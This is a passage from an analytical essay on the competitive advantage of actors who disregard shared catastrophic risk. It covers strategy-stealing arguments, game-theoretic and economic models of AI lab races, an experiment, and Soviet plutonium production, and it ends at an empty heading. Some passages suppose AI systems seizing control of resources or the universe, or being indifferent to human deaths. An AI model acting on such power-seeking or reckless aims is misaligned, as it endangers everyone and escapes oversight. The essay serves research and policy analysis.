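# The competitive advantage of accepting catastrophic risks that everyone bears

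## Why not caring about catastrophe can be an advantage

States, companies and other rivals often have to choose between a fast method that might cause a catastrophe and a slower one that probably would not. When the catastrophe would fall on everyone, a competitor who gives it little or no weight, called a *reckless actor* here, can use the fast method freely. A rival who cares about the catastrophe has to either hold back or use the fast method too. A *cautious actor* gives up speed or gain to lower the chance of such a catastrophe. These terms describe only how competitors weigh this kind of risk, so a reckless actor may be law-abiding, well-meaning and very good at its work.

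Much of the theory comes from writers on artificial intelligence, though much of the evidence comes from older rivalries over nuclear weapons, spaceflight and banking. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that states that do not put power first will probably lose influence to states that do, and that this may threaten catastrophe even if the AI systems are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intend. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, a series of short posts, the AI researcher Thomas Larsen suggests as an extreme example that AIs that each faithfully serve whoever they work for might compete so hard that they boil the oceans.

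### The strategy-stealing assumption

One can reasonably argue that recklessness should give very little advantage, because a cautious actor can do anything a reckless rival does to gain ground. Game theorists call this kind of reasoning strategy-stealing. In certain symmetric board games, for example, the second player cannot have a guaranteed win, because the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use the second player's winning strategy.

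Jessica Taylor proved a related result for many players in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. Each player picks an action and receives a share of some total. Shares are never negative and always add up to one (the "unit sum"), and the game is symmetric, so swapping two players along with their actions swaps their shares. Suppose a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number k > 1, and knows what policy everyone else follows. The coalition can then secure at least (k − 1)/k of the total in expectation. To see why, take k = 100 and a minority of 1% of the players. The majority divides itself into 99 groups, each the size of the minority, and each group independently copies the minority's policy. By symmetry, all 100 groups expect the same share, so the majority expects 99% of the total.

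The theorem's guarantee does not cover a minority, and Taylor points out that copying could be hard in practice, because the majority has to know the minority's policy and because a good move depends on one's situation. For example, a plan that makes the owner of a harbour rich may be useless to someone inland.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano turned this result into a working premise for thinking about AI. He imagines a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control the other 99%. The assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later what to use it for. For example, two investors with opposite aims can buy the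 same shares and differ only in how they spend the proceeds.

Christiano treats the assumption as a good enough approximation to reason from, though he does not think it is strictly true and lists eleven ways it could fail. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and frequent critic of the idea, objected in the essay's comments that the word "assumption" described a goal to work towards. Christiano answered that he had meant a premise for use in other arguments.

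Recklessness, the eighth item on the list, can be an advantage because agents who place no weight on the world's survival are free to pursue productive but risky strategies. More cautious agents could usually take the same steps, but would gain less from them because they would be gambling with something they value. Taylor's theorem doesn't protect against this, since the shares in her game always add up to one. No move can shrink the total, so the game can't represent a catastrophe.

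Christiano nevertheless thinks that recklessness "isn't a big deal", because it seems much easier to kill everyone on purpose than by accident. Fewer people are trying to kill everyone than might do it by accident, but he doesn't think the difference is large enough to make accidents the greater danger. He adds that this depends on what technology exists, and that he could easily be wrong about it even today.

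Even if he is right, his argument ranks two causes of extinction and doesn't measure how much ground a reckless competitor gains. A dangerous method can put its user years ahead while adding little to the total risk of extinction compared with what deliberate killers add. A catastrophe well short of extinction can also be bad enough to deter a careful rival.

The essay closes by arguing that a large coalition need not copy anyone, because a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad. This seems to be a stronger reply to me-too arguments of every kind. But it only works if the majority can see what the minority is doing, agrees that it is bad and can intervene in time. It also requires a majority to exist, and two powers of equal size are badly placed to police each other.

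### Where recklessness comes from

Few people are indifferent to the end of the world, yet recklessness is common. Most of it has more ordinary causes, and the cause matters because it determines what might change the actor's behaviour.

In theory, an AI could be completely indifferent to human deaths. If it wanted only paperclips, it would lose nothing it valued when people died, as long as the factories kept running. Better evidence about the danger would not change its behavior, and neither would having to pay for the harm to people, unless paying left it with fewer paperclips.

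A *growth maximizer*, an owner of resources whose only aim is to increase them as fast as possible, often does care about catastrophe. If the catastrophe would destroy the growth maximizer too, it stands to lose everything it has and everything it would have gained. It therefore weighs the danger against the extra growth, and may well decide that the danger is too high.

Such an actor tends to be reckless because it is risk-neutral, meaning that it values a gamble at its average payoff. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a risk-neutral AI with an even chance of seizing the universe would turn down any payment smaller than half the universe. The paper proposes that companies instead train AIs to value each extra dollar less than the last. In one of its examples, such an AI prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of total control.

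Attitudes to risk also matter when a whole society chooses. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how much extinction risk a planner who weighs the population's welfare would accept for the faster growth that AI might bring. The answer depends on risk aversion, measured by how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When this parameter is 1.5 or 2, the planner accepts almost no risk.

A more patient population accepts more risk if extinction would come at once or never, because it puts a higher value on the long growth that follows survival. But if extinction would come some years after the gains begin, greater patience leads it to accept less. A short horizon therefore makes people reckless mainly when the gains arrive before the danger, as they do for an official who will have retired by the time a waste tank leaks.

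An actor can also understand a danger and dislike it, but take the risk because most of the harm would fall on others. The part of a risk that falls on people other than the one who takes it and gains from it is an *externalized risk*. Limited liability creates some of it by law, because it caps what a bank's shareholders can lose. Owning only a small share of what is at risk also creates it. A company that owns a thousandth of the world's wealth and considers only its own holdings counts about a thousandth of a worldwide loss, while it keeps its whole gain.

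Some actors are reckless by mistake. In the talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that agents who reflect less may have a competitive advantage, even though they are making a mistake by their own standards. They would have held back if they had thought about the consequences. Competition makes this worse. If ten laboratories each form an honest but imperfect estimate of how dangerous a method is, the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to use it first. Evidence can help correct such mistakes, but it does much less to deter a competitor who already understands the danger and expects others to bear it.

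### Shared and private risk

How much recklessness changes the balance between rivals depends on who else the risk could harm. If it comes true, a *private risk* harms only the actor who took it, while a *shared risk* harms all competitors and bystanders, no matter who took it.

Suppose two actors start with equal resources. The cautious one grows by 10% a year. The reckless one grows by 15% a year, with a 2% chance of ruin each year. The chance of avoiding ruin for 20 years is 67% (0.98^20). If that happens, the cautious actor will have 6.7 times its starting resources (1.10^20) and the reckless actor will have 16.4 times (1.15^20), which is 71% of their combined total.

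If the risk is private, the reckless actor has a 67% chance of avoiding ruin and holding 71% of the total, so its expected share is 47%. The cautious actor's expected share is slightly higher, at 53%, because it holds 29% if its rival survives and everything in the one case in three where its rival is ruined.

If the risk is shared, the reckless actor still expects 47%, since ruin leaves it with nothing either way. The cautious actor's expectation drops from 53% to 19%, and the remaining third goes to nobody. Sharing the risk removes what the cautious actor gained from care, which was the chance of outlasting a ruined rival. The loss is larger over 40 years, when the cautious actor would expect 62% under private risk but 6% under shared risk, and the reckless actor would expect 38% under both.

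Whether the gamble is good for the reckless actor depends on what it wants to maximize. The gamble slightly lowers its share of the total, to 47% from the 50% it would hold if it also grew at the safe rate. But its expected amount is higher, because 15% growth with a 2% yearly chance of losing everything averages 12.7% a year, compared with 10% for the safe method. A risk-neutral growth maximizer would take that bet unless the yearly chance of ruin rose above about 4.3%, where the danger cancels the extra growth. An actor with no interest in surviving would go on even then.

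History would also overstate the value of boldness in this example, because races that ended in ruin for everyone leave no one to record them. An observer who sees only the lucky runs will conclude that boldness is worth 71% to the reckless actor, when its expected value was 47%.

### Wei Dai's button game

The cautious actor in that example never reacts to what its rival does. Dai has since modeled the objection to strategy-stealing as a small game in which both sides think ahead. In this game, being reckless gives a side an advantage before anyone has taken a risk.

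At most one of two players, A and B, can win. A, the cautious player, would rather win but considers a victory for B far better than ruin for both. B considers losing to A just as bad as ruin.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and has three options. A can press a button, which gives A a 60% chance of winning and carries a 40% chance of ruining both players. A can surrender, in which case B wins. Or A can pass, and B then gets the same three options with the roles reversed. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

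We can solve the game by working backward from B's choice. If A passes, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and surrendering is worth nothing, so B presses. Passing therefore gives A 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Pressing gives A 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and surrendering gives A 2 for certain, so A surrenders.

B wins outright and nobody touches the button. There are no accidents or near misses to count, yet the button has doubled B's payoff from 1.5 to 3. It has also cut A's payoff to 2, from the 2.5 A would expect if both players passed.

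B's advantage depends on B being reckless, A being cautious, and A knowing what B is like. If B were as concerned as A, and so also valued a rival's victory at 2, passing would be worth 2.5 to whoever holds the button. Both players would pass, and each would have an even chance of winning. If A were instead as indifferent as B, and so put no value on B's victory, A would press at once, and both players would face a 40% chance of ruin. Christiano's list includes a similar case under bargaining, in which a 1% minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half, and the other 99% cannot copy the threat.

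### How much of the contest is constant-sum

Dai's explanation is that the game violates the unit-sum condition in Taylor's theorem, because the two players' payoffs add up to 3 if A wins, 5 if B wins and 0 if both lose. Dai argues that technological races obviously violate this condition too.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Dai had named as relying on the assumption, replied that if people had almost completely solved AI alignment, the contest would be close to constant-sum for anyone who cares mainly about the long run. Such people care mostly about long-run resources, and one side's gain in those is roughly the other's loss. Greenblatt allowed a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would destroy everything it reached. He also agreed that without a solution to alignment, strategies cannot really be copied.

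They also disagreed about space. Dai argued that rivals could use up resources to grab more territory. In Dai's model, two players each own half of one galaxy and spend some of it competing for a second, which they divide in proportion to what they spent. In equilibrium, each player spends 0.25 of a galaxy, half of what it owns, and they split the second galaxy evenly. Each ends with 0.75 of a galaxy when each could have had 1. Greenblatt guessed, without much confidence, that a tiny fraction of resources is enough to send a huge number of probes at nearly top speed, so spending more gains little.

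I would leave the disagreement about probes to physicists, since the question here mostly does not depend on who is right. Greenblatt's reply applies once alignment is solved and the worst accidents are over, whereas a race to build a dangerous technology happens before then. During the race, the total is plainly not constant, since either side can reduce it to zero.

Carlsmith's talk distinguishes negative-sum dynamics from failures of strategy-stealing. In a negative-sum dynamic, competition leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative. Arms races are the usual example. Dai's two galaxies are another, since the players are identical, waste the same amount, and would both sign an agreement to stop. Coordination may be hard, but everyone wants it to succeed. In a failure of strategy-stealing, some values are at a disadvantage even if nobody wastes anything, and the side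 with the advantage has no reason to give it up.

For the hard version, Carlsmith imagines "locust-like" value systems, which are pure growth maximizers. When they reach a new galaxy, they burn it to travel 1% faster towards the next one. A paperclip maximizer would find this crazy, since it wants the galaxy for paperclips, and would gladly agree that neither side should burn galaxies. The growth maximizer would refuse, because it wants to consume resources quickly. Carlsmith proposes preventing such actors from arising or growing strong, but acknowledges that the necessary control could become totalitarian or cause stagnation.

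There are two reasons to discount the example. Carlsmith concedes that it is a little like cheating to search all possible values for the one that does best against yours. A commenter on the talk also thought it about 80% likely that defence has the upper hand in space, so unrestrained growth maximizers would reduce the future's expected value by perhaps a fifth. But even without this example, it matters whether an actor minds catastrophe. A reckless government that would perish in the catastrophe can gain from a treaty if it minds perishing, but if it truly does not mind, others have to stop it or pay it.

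### Matching, deterring and forbidding

Besides surrendering, a cautious actor can respond to a reckless rival in three ways. It can *match* the rival by taking the same risks, *deter* it by threatening to penalize it, or *forbid* the risk by binding everyone to a ban or limit.

Suppose that in the 20-year example the cautious actor matches its rival by switching to the fast method, which adds an independent 2% yearly chance of shared ruin. Each side now expects 22% of the total. The cautious actor gains about three percentage points compared with not switching, but the chance that everyone is ruined rises from 33% to 55%. An actor that looked only at its own share would match, while one that cared much about the catastrophe would think the gain far too small to justify the added risk.

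A small penalty seems enough to deter B in the button game. B prefers pressing to passing by only 0.3, so B will pass if a threatened penalty lowers its expected payoff from pressing by more than that, and A no longer needs to surrender. This works only if the penalty is credible and B still has something to lose.

A *common rule* forbids the risky method to all competitors at once, so none loses ground by obeying it. If both actors in the 20-year example keep to the safe method, each expects 50% and neither faces ruin. Checking that the other side complies is difficult, and the arithmetic leaves this out. Formal models of AI races include some of the missing factors, such as what each side knows about the other's progress.

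Finding out which response works requires comparing real rivalries, from the first plutonium plants to current proposals for limits on AI. For each rivalry, we need to know who took the risk and who bore it, what speed or gain it brought, what careful rivals did, and what followed. The effect on speed is usually the hardest to establish, because programmes that cut corners often also had more money, more political backing or better spies, and nobody ran the same programme again at a safer pace.

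## What race models say a reckless competitor gains

A model of a race can hold money, talent and luck fixed and change only how much one side cares about disaster. But the modeller has to assume how much speed a competitor gains by taking a given risk, and that assumption can determine the result.

### Trading safety for speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built one of the simplest race models in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and the winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster.

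Suppose a careful team has a capability of 0.8 and chooses a safety level of 0.6. Its score, capability minus safety, is 0.2, so it loses to a team with a capability of 0.3 and no safety, and disaster is certain. If the careful team had lowered its safety to just under 0.5, it would have won, and the world would have had an almost even chance of avoiding disaster. Partly matching a reckless rival can therefore be the safer choice for a team with a big enough lead.

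The size of the reckless team's advantage is an assumption of the model, not a finding. The formula subtracts safety from capability, so each unit of safety cancels one unit of capability. If it cancelled only half a unit, the careful team would score 0.5 and win without giving up any safety.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams take more risk the more they know about each other's capabilities. But each team in their model chooses only once, so it can't respond to a rival slowing down by slowing down too.

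### When to stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other. Both develop a technology at the same steady speed until they stop, and a firm that has stopped can't restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Until both firms have stopped, the *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time of a disaster given that none has happened yet, depends only on how advanced the leading firm is. After that, it is zero. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

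A firm deciding whether to continue development compares the expected growth in its profits with the risk of catastrophe. If another month of development would permanently raise its profits by 5%, and the risk is 3% a month, it continues. Once the risk reaches 5% a month, the expected loss cancels the gain and the firm stops.

If each firm sees the other's decisions immediately, neither goes past the point where it would stop if its rival were level with it and not advancing. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and, with no one to keep up with, stop too.

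Even so, competition can lead firms to keep developing a technology despite a high risk of disaster. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm earns a share of a prize that grows with its own technology. With values they plot, their formulas imply that two firms with fixed, equal shares stop when the cumulative chance of disaster has reached about 22%. If being ahead wins a larger share, they can continue until it has reached about 78%. Both firms have reason to avoid disaster, since each would lose all its future profits.

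Firms may also take time to notice that a rival has stopped. Until then, the firm that stopped falls behind, and its rival's continued development can still cause the disaster. If detection is slow enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which neither firm can gain by changing its plan alone and disaster is certain. If detection is fast enough, both firms always stop eventually, but each would prefer to stop second, so they go past the original stopping point by an amount that shrinks as detection gets faster.

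In some cases, an endless race can sustain itself only if competitors are very slow to detect that a rival has stopped. In the paper's main numerical example, if the unit of time is a year, disaster arrives after an average of one year of racing, yet racing forever is an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average. Surviving is worth so much more than a short race that even a small chance of being noticed in time justifies stopping.

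### Rivals who never stop

That result holds only if each firm is sure that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh add a "crazy type", a firm that never stops, whatever its rival does. Their example shows what this recklessness is worth. The figures below are expected discounted profits in years of current profit, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What the firms do | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
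| Both stop at once | 10 | 10 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| A stops and B never does | 0.74 | 1.67 |

If its rival stops, a reckless firm earns more than twice as much as the rival, and about 40% more than it would if the rival kept racing. But it earns only a sixth of what it would if both firms stopped.

Stopping alone does not delay disaster, because the danger depends only on the leader, and it lowers the cautious firm's profits in the meantime. Matching the competitor would be less attractive if each firm's research added its own danger, as in the 20-year example of the previous section.

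In practice, a firm doesn't know which type it faces. What it should do depends on its trust, meaning how likely it thinks the rival is to be rational. Fudenberg and Koh find three zones:

- With low trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- With medium trust, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop at once and another in which they race forever.
- With high trust, stopping at once is still an equilibrium, and two rational firms are unlikely to race forever in any equilibrium. The paper's upper limit on that probability falls with the square of the odds that a rival is rational.

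If news takes two years on average in the same example, the medium zone starts when a firm gives its rival about a 9% chance of being rational, and the high zone starts at about 17%. At 50%, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%. These very low thresholds depend on the assumed numbers, which make mutual restraint worth more than eight times as much as a race. The thresholds would be higher for firms that stood to lose less.

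Faster detection of whether a rival has stopped can make things worse before it makes them better, because there are two ways to stop. If the firms agree to stop together on a set date, each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other really stopped, and faster detection reduces what a firm loses by cheating this way. One firm can instead stop first and hope that its rival follows, and faster detection also reduces what it loses by doing so.

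Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news takes more than about 28 months on average to arrive, an agreed stop can hold. If it takes between about seven and 28 months, waiting to check is too tempting and nobody wants to go first, so every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it takes less than about seven months, going first becomes worthwhile.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down, pause and restart whenever they like. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, slower than full-speed development, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm is ahead of it. Firms that keep level with safety research are "pacing". Racing is the only equilibrium if the risk is low, pacing is the only one if it is high, and both are possible in between. These results assume that each firm can see the other's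 progress, but companies can conceal how advanced their systems are.

The paper then assumes that new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before deployment. If safety research moves at half speed and capabilities stay hidden for a year, a firm that breaks a pacing arrangement gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work before its rival can react. At low risk, a firm gains by cheating however short the delay. At intermediate risk, the arrangement holds only if the delay is below some limit. If the risk is high enough, it holds however long the delay, because racing ahead is a bad idea even if undetected. An outside evaluator working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

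### Does a shared catastrophe cancel out?

In these models, greater danger generally encourages restraint. David Tan, a finance researcher, first argued in December 2025 that it may not. The current version of the paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), describes a race in which the first player to deploy an AI takes nearly everything, while a catastrophe would hurt both players equally, whoever caused it. The catastrophe therefore counts equally against deploying first and against letting the rival deploy first, so its size has no effect on the decision.

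In a simplified version with made-up numbers, the first player to deploy wins a prize worth 100 and the second gets nothing. Whoever deploys first, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which each player loses 1,000. Deploying first is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120, and letting the rival go first is worth −200. Deploying first is better by 80, although both players would prefer that nobody deployed. If each player's loss were 10,000, the two values would be −1,920 and −2,000, and the difference would still be 80.

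Tan uses "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss. The region widens as the catastrophe gets worse, because more deployments carry an expected loss while the players' reasons to deploy stay the same.

The argument depends heavily on the rival being certain to deploy. Suppose that if you wait, there is some chance your rival will wait too, which gives you both a payoff of zero. In the example, waiting is better once that chance exceeds 40%. If the catastrophe meant a loss of 10,000, the chance would only have to exceed 4%. So unless the rival is certain to deploy, a worse catastrophe strengthens the case for restraint.

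It also depends on both players being equally dangerous. If the rival would deploy more carefully, with an 11% chance of catastrophe, letting it go first would be worth −110, which is better than −120. If the rival would be more careless, with a 30% chance, letting it go first would be worth −300. So if a cautious actor believes its rival is more reckless, a worse potential catastrophe gives it a stronger reason to race. This seems to me the most worrying version of the argument, because each side can easily believe that the other is more reckless.

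The winner-takes-all assumption matters less, at least in this example. The cautious player in the button game valued a rival's victory two thirds as much as its own. If second place were worth the same fraction here, or 67, the advantage of deploying first would shrink from 80 to about 26.

Tan contrasts the result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan attributes this difference to the starting point, since their players decide whether to start a race and Tan's are already in one. That seems right, but it means the two models differ mainly in whether a rival can still be persuaded to stop. Real races presumably differ in this too, and the same race may change from year to year.

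Danger can also lose its deterrent effect when a technology remains dangerous even after both firms stop developing it. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin* that models this case, Fudenberg and Koh show that higher background risk prolongs the race, because firms that may soon lose everything anyway have less to protect.

Tan proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe system privately liable, or sharing the prize so that coming second is less bad. Either would change the payoffs so that the decision no longer depends only on who finishes first. Tan argues that liability would still deter developers even though nobody could collect damages after human extinction, since a developer can't know in advance that a failure would kill everyone.

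### A race with numbers

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) estimates how much these incentives might matter in a race between three AI labs. Each lab always uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and divides the rest between serving customers and research on more capable models. The race begins with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. More capable models are more dangerous, but safety knowledge accumulates and reduces the danger. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

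Slowing down costs a lab less time than one might expect. If it spends a share x of its computing power on capability research, it finishes after T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

A lab that spends half its computing power on this research finishes in 18 months, and one that spends a quarter finishes in 22.1 months. The difference is only about four months, partly because doubling the computing power spent on the research speeds it up by only about 40%. Each lab's total computing power also doubles every six months, so a slower lab reaches each later stage with more of it.

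In Gan's model, each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival to the commercial prize by about 1.08. If a lab lost four months by halving its research while the other two carried on, its chance of winning would fall from 33% to about 27%.

Gan compares the race with a rule that gives every lab the same research share, chosen to maximize the labs' combined value. The rule does not count losses to the public.

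| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The difference comes from how far the risk must fall before each decision-maker will wait. Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly hazard rates added up over the whole race) by 0.25 percentage points, which is just enough to make up for getting the profits a month later. A racing lab requires about 8.3 points. Of the difference, 0.5 points come from the lab counting only the third of the damage that would fall on itself, and 7.5 come from its fear of losing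 the prize.

These inputs are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose to spend 50%. The first row of the table is therefore mostly an assumption, and only the other rows show what would happen if the incentives changed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, the common rule would lower it to 3.8%. The full rule would mean almost no capability research for nearly six years, which goes far beyond most proposals. The version that allows at most a year's delay is probably closer to what governments might accept, and it leaves the chance of catastrophe at 47%.

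Requiring labs to do more safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe much less if they can still race. If every lab must spend 25% of its computing power on safety, racing labs put all the rest into capability research and leave nothing for serving customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%, but it would be 4.1% if the labs also followed a common rule on speed. An agreement that covers safety but not speed, such as the White House accord of September 2026, does not remove the incentive to race.

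Restraint by one lab also reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If a single lab cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06%, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve. By Gan's formula for the prize, the restrained lab's chance of winning would fall from 33% to about 1%.

The number of competitors also matters. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, more of it goes towards speed. Gan assumes that each additional lab brings its own computing power, and still finds that more labs mean more danger. Ideal open source, with labs publishing every finding immediately, would end the race in this model because no lab could get ahead. In practice, releases are late and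 incomplete, and foreign rivals can read them.

### A lab that counts none of the danger

Gan's labs are selfish but not fully reckless, since each counts the third of the damage that falls on itself. We can use the same equations to work out what a lab would gain by counting none of the damage. The results below are inferences from the model and assume that the other two labs' choices stay fixed.

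Such a lab has no reason to slow down, so it spends the maximum 95% on capability research and finishes in 14.6 months. If the others race as usual, it finishes 3.4 months before them. Its chance of winning the prize rises from 33% to about 39%, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 75% to about 77%. The advantage is fairly small because the ordinary labs are already taking most of the available risk.

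But if the other two labs keep to the common rule's 0.06%, the reckless lab finishes more than four years ahead of them. An ordinary selfish lab would also break away, but a rough interpolation of Gan's results suggests it would spend only about 4% on capability research.

| Rivals keep to the common rule | Ordinary selfish lab | Reckless lab |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | about 35 months | 14.6 months |
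| Chance of winning the prize if there is no catastrophe | about 86% | about 97% |
| Chance of catastrophe | about 17% | about 45% |
| Chance of surviving and winning | about 71% | about 53% |

Most of a reckless lab's advantage over cautious rivals comes from ordinary selfishness. Total indifference to catastrophe adds about 11 percentage points to its chance of winning, but also so much danger that the lab is less likely to end up with the prize. A lab that cared only about collecting the prize would therefore avoid this extra risk, while one that ignored catastrophe, or was sure it would not happen, would accept it.

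### An experiment on falling behind

People may not behave like the firms in these models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Participants played in pairs, as two companies developing a technology. In each round, each participant chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, far more than the 0.6 to 2.4 units available per round.

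The winner could also suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Only the winner bore this risk, and the loser did not inherit the prize. So the experiment did not reward players for outlasting a ruined rival, which had made caution advantageous in the 20-year example.

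After the first round, participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. There was practically no difference between the 60% and 90% conditions (0.03 standard deviations), although the researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90%. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, did not predict how they played.

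The 10% group took more risks, by about a third of a standard deviation. However, the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Some of the difference may reflect who took part.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weak. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34% in one statistical model (p = 0.048) and 27% in another (p = 0.11). When a player had just chosen unsafe development and the opponent had not, each step behind lowered the estimated odds. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

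The evidence that people match their rivals is stronger, though it comes from the same unplanned analysis. Participants' odds of choosing unsafe development were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after an opponent's unsafe choice, depending on the model. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that earlier play shapes both players' choices, so the increase may not be entirely a response to the last round.

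## Plutonium production in the Soviet Union and the United States

Race models require an assumption about how much speed a competitor gains by taking risks. The rush to make plutonium for the first American and Soviet atomic bombs offers some evidence, because the two countries built similar factories a few years apart and exposed their workers to very different amounts of radiation. The American plant was at Hanford, in Washington State, and the Soviet one, now called Mayak, was near the town of Kyshtym in the Urals.

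To make plutonium, workers irradiate uranium in a nuclear reactor, store it under water while its short-lived radioactivity decays, and then dissolve it in acid to separate the plutonium. Every step produces waste and can expose people to radiation, so managers in a hurry can save time at each one by taking fewer precautions.

The harm was regional, falling on workers, prisoners and villagers, and hardly at all on the rival country or the Soviet leaders who demanded speed. The case therefore lets us test whether skipping protection speeds up production, but we can learn little from it about risking everyone's survival.

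### Two timetables

| | Hanford | Mayak |
|---|---|---|
| Construction begins | March 1943 | November 1945 |
| First reactor starts | September 1944 | June 1948 |
| First plutonium leaves the separation plant | February 1945 | February 1949 |
| Country's first bomb test | July 1945 | August 1949 |
| From construction to test | 28 months | 45 months |

The Soviet Union accepted more harm and was slower at every stage, but this does not show that carelessness slowed it down. The United States had a much larger economy that the war had left intact, and by early 1945 it had three reactors running at Hanford, each designed for 250 megawatts. Mayak had one reactor, designed for 100 megawatts. Whether accepting harm gave the Soviet Union an advantage depends on how long Mayak would have taken if it had protected people better. The best evidence is a repair in early 1949, when Mayak's managers had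 to choose between a safe method and a dangerous one.

### The repair of 1949

Mayak's first reactor was a stack of graphite with 1,124 vertical fuel channels. Each held a column of uranium blocks inside an aluminium tube, cooled by flowing water. As soon as the reactor reached full power in June 1948, one channel got too little water, and its fuel overheated and fused to the graphite. Brokhovich, who worked at the plant, recalls in the memoir *The Tragedy of I. V. Kurchatov* (1997) that workers could not drill the channel clear. Igor Kurchatov, the project's chief scientist, feared a fire but restarted the reactor with the fused fuel still glowing inside. A second channel fused in July.

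The aluminium tubes were also corroding and leaking. Water in the graphite absorbs neutrons and can stifle the chain reaction. According to *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (Diakov, 2011), operators stopped the reactor for up to ten hours after each leak to dry the graphite with air. By January 1949 the leaks were so frequent that the operators shut the reactor down to replace all the tubes.

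In *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, the biologist and historian Zhores Medvedev describes two ways the project's leaders could have the reactor unloaded. The safe method was to drop the fuel blocks out of the bottom into a pool of water, as in normal unloading, and send them on for separation. But the fall could damage the blocks' thin aluminium casings, making them unfit for reuse, and there was not enough fresh uranium for another load. The leaders, including Kurchatov and the security chief Lavrentiy Beria, chose the dangerous method of pulling the blocks out through the top, inspecting them by hand and putting the good ones back.

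Men lifted the blocks with suction cups and grippers on strings, put them in buckets of water and carried them out of the building for checking. They worked six-hour shifts around the clock and removed 39,000 blocks in 39 days. The chief engineer, Efim Slavsky, wrote that all the male staff took part, along with thousands of prisoners. Brokhovich recalls that the managers paid by the block, so those who took the most radiation earned the most, and that the managers halved the rate once the job was done. The reactor restarted on 26 March.

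Kurchatov joined in the sorting. His film badge, now in the plant's museum, recorded a dose of about 0.4 sieverts (Sv) in a single day, though the date is unclear. A dose of about 1 Sv received quickly can cause radiation sickness, and many countries now limit nuclear workers to an average of 0.02 Sv a year. The Soviet limit, set in August 1948, was 0.3 Sv a year. According to *The Formation of the Atomic Industry in the Urals* (Bochkareva, 2020), 33% of the reactor staff received about 0.6 Sv in 1949, and another 20% received more than 1.5 Sv. These figures cover the whole year, not just the repair, and exclude the prisoners, who had no dosimeters.

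Medvedev believes the repair had more victims than the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, but that is a guess, since nobody knows what happened to the prisoners. He also takes the 39,000 blocks to be the whole load. Diakov says most channels held 70 blocks, which makes a full load of about 79,000. That better fits Brokhovich's account, in which the men pulled out only enough blocks to make up for the shortage of new ones.

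### How much time the repair saved

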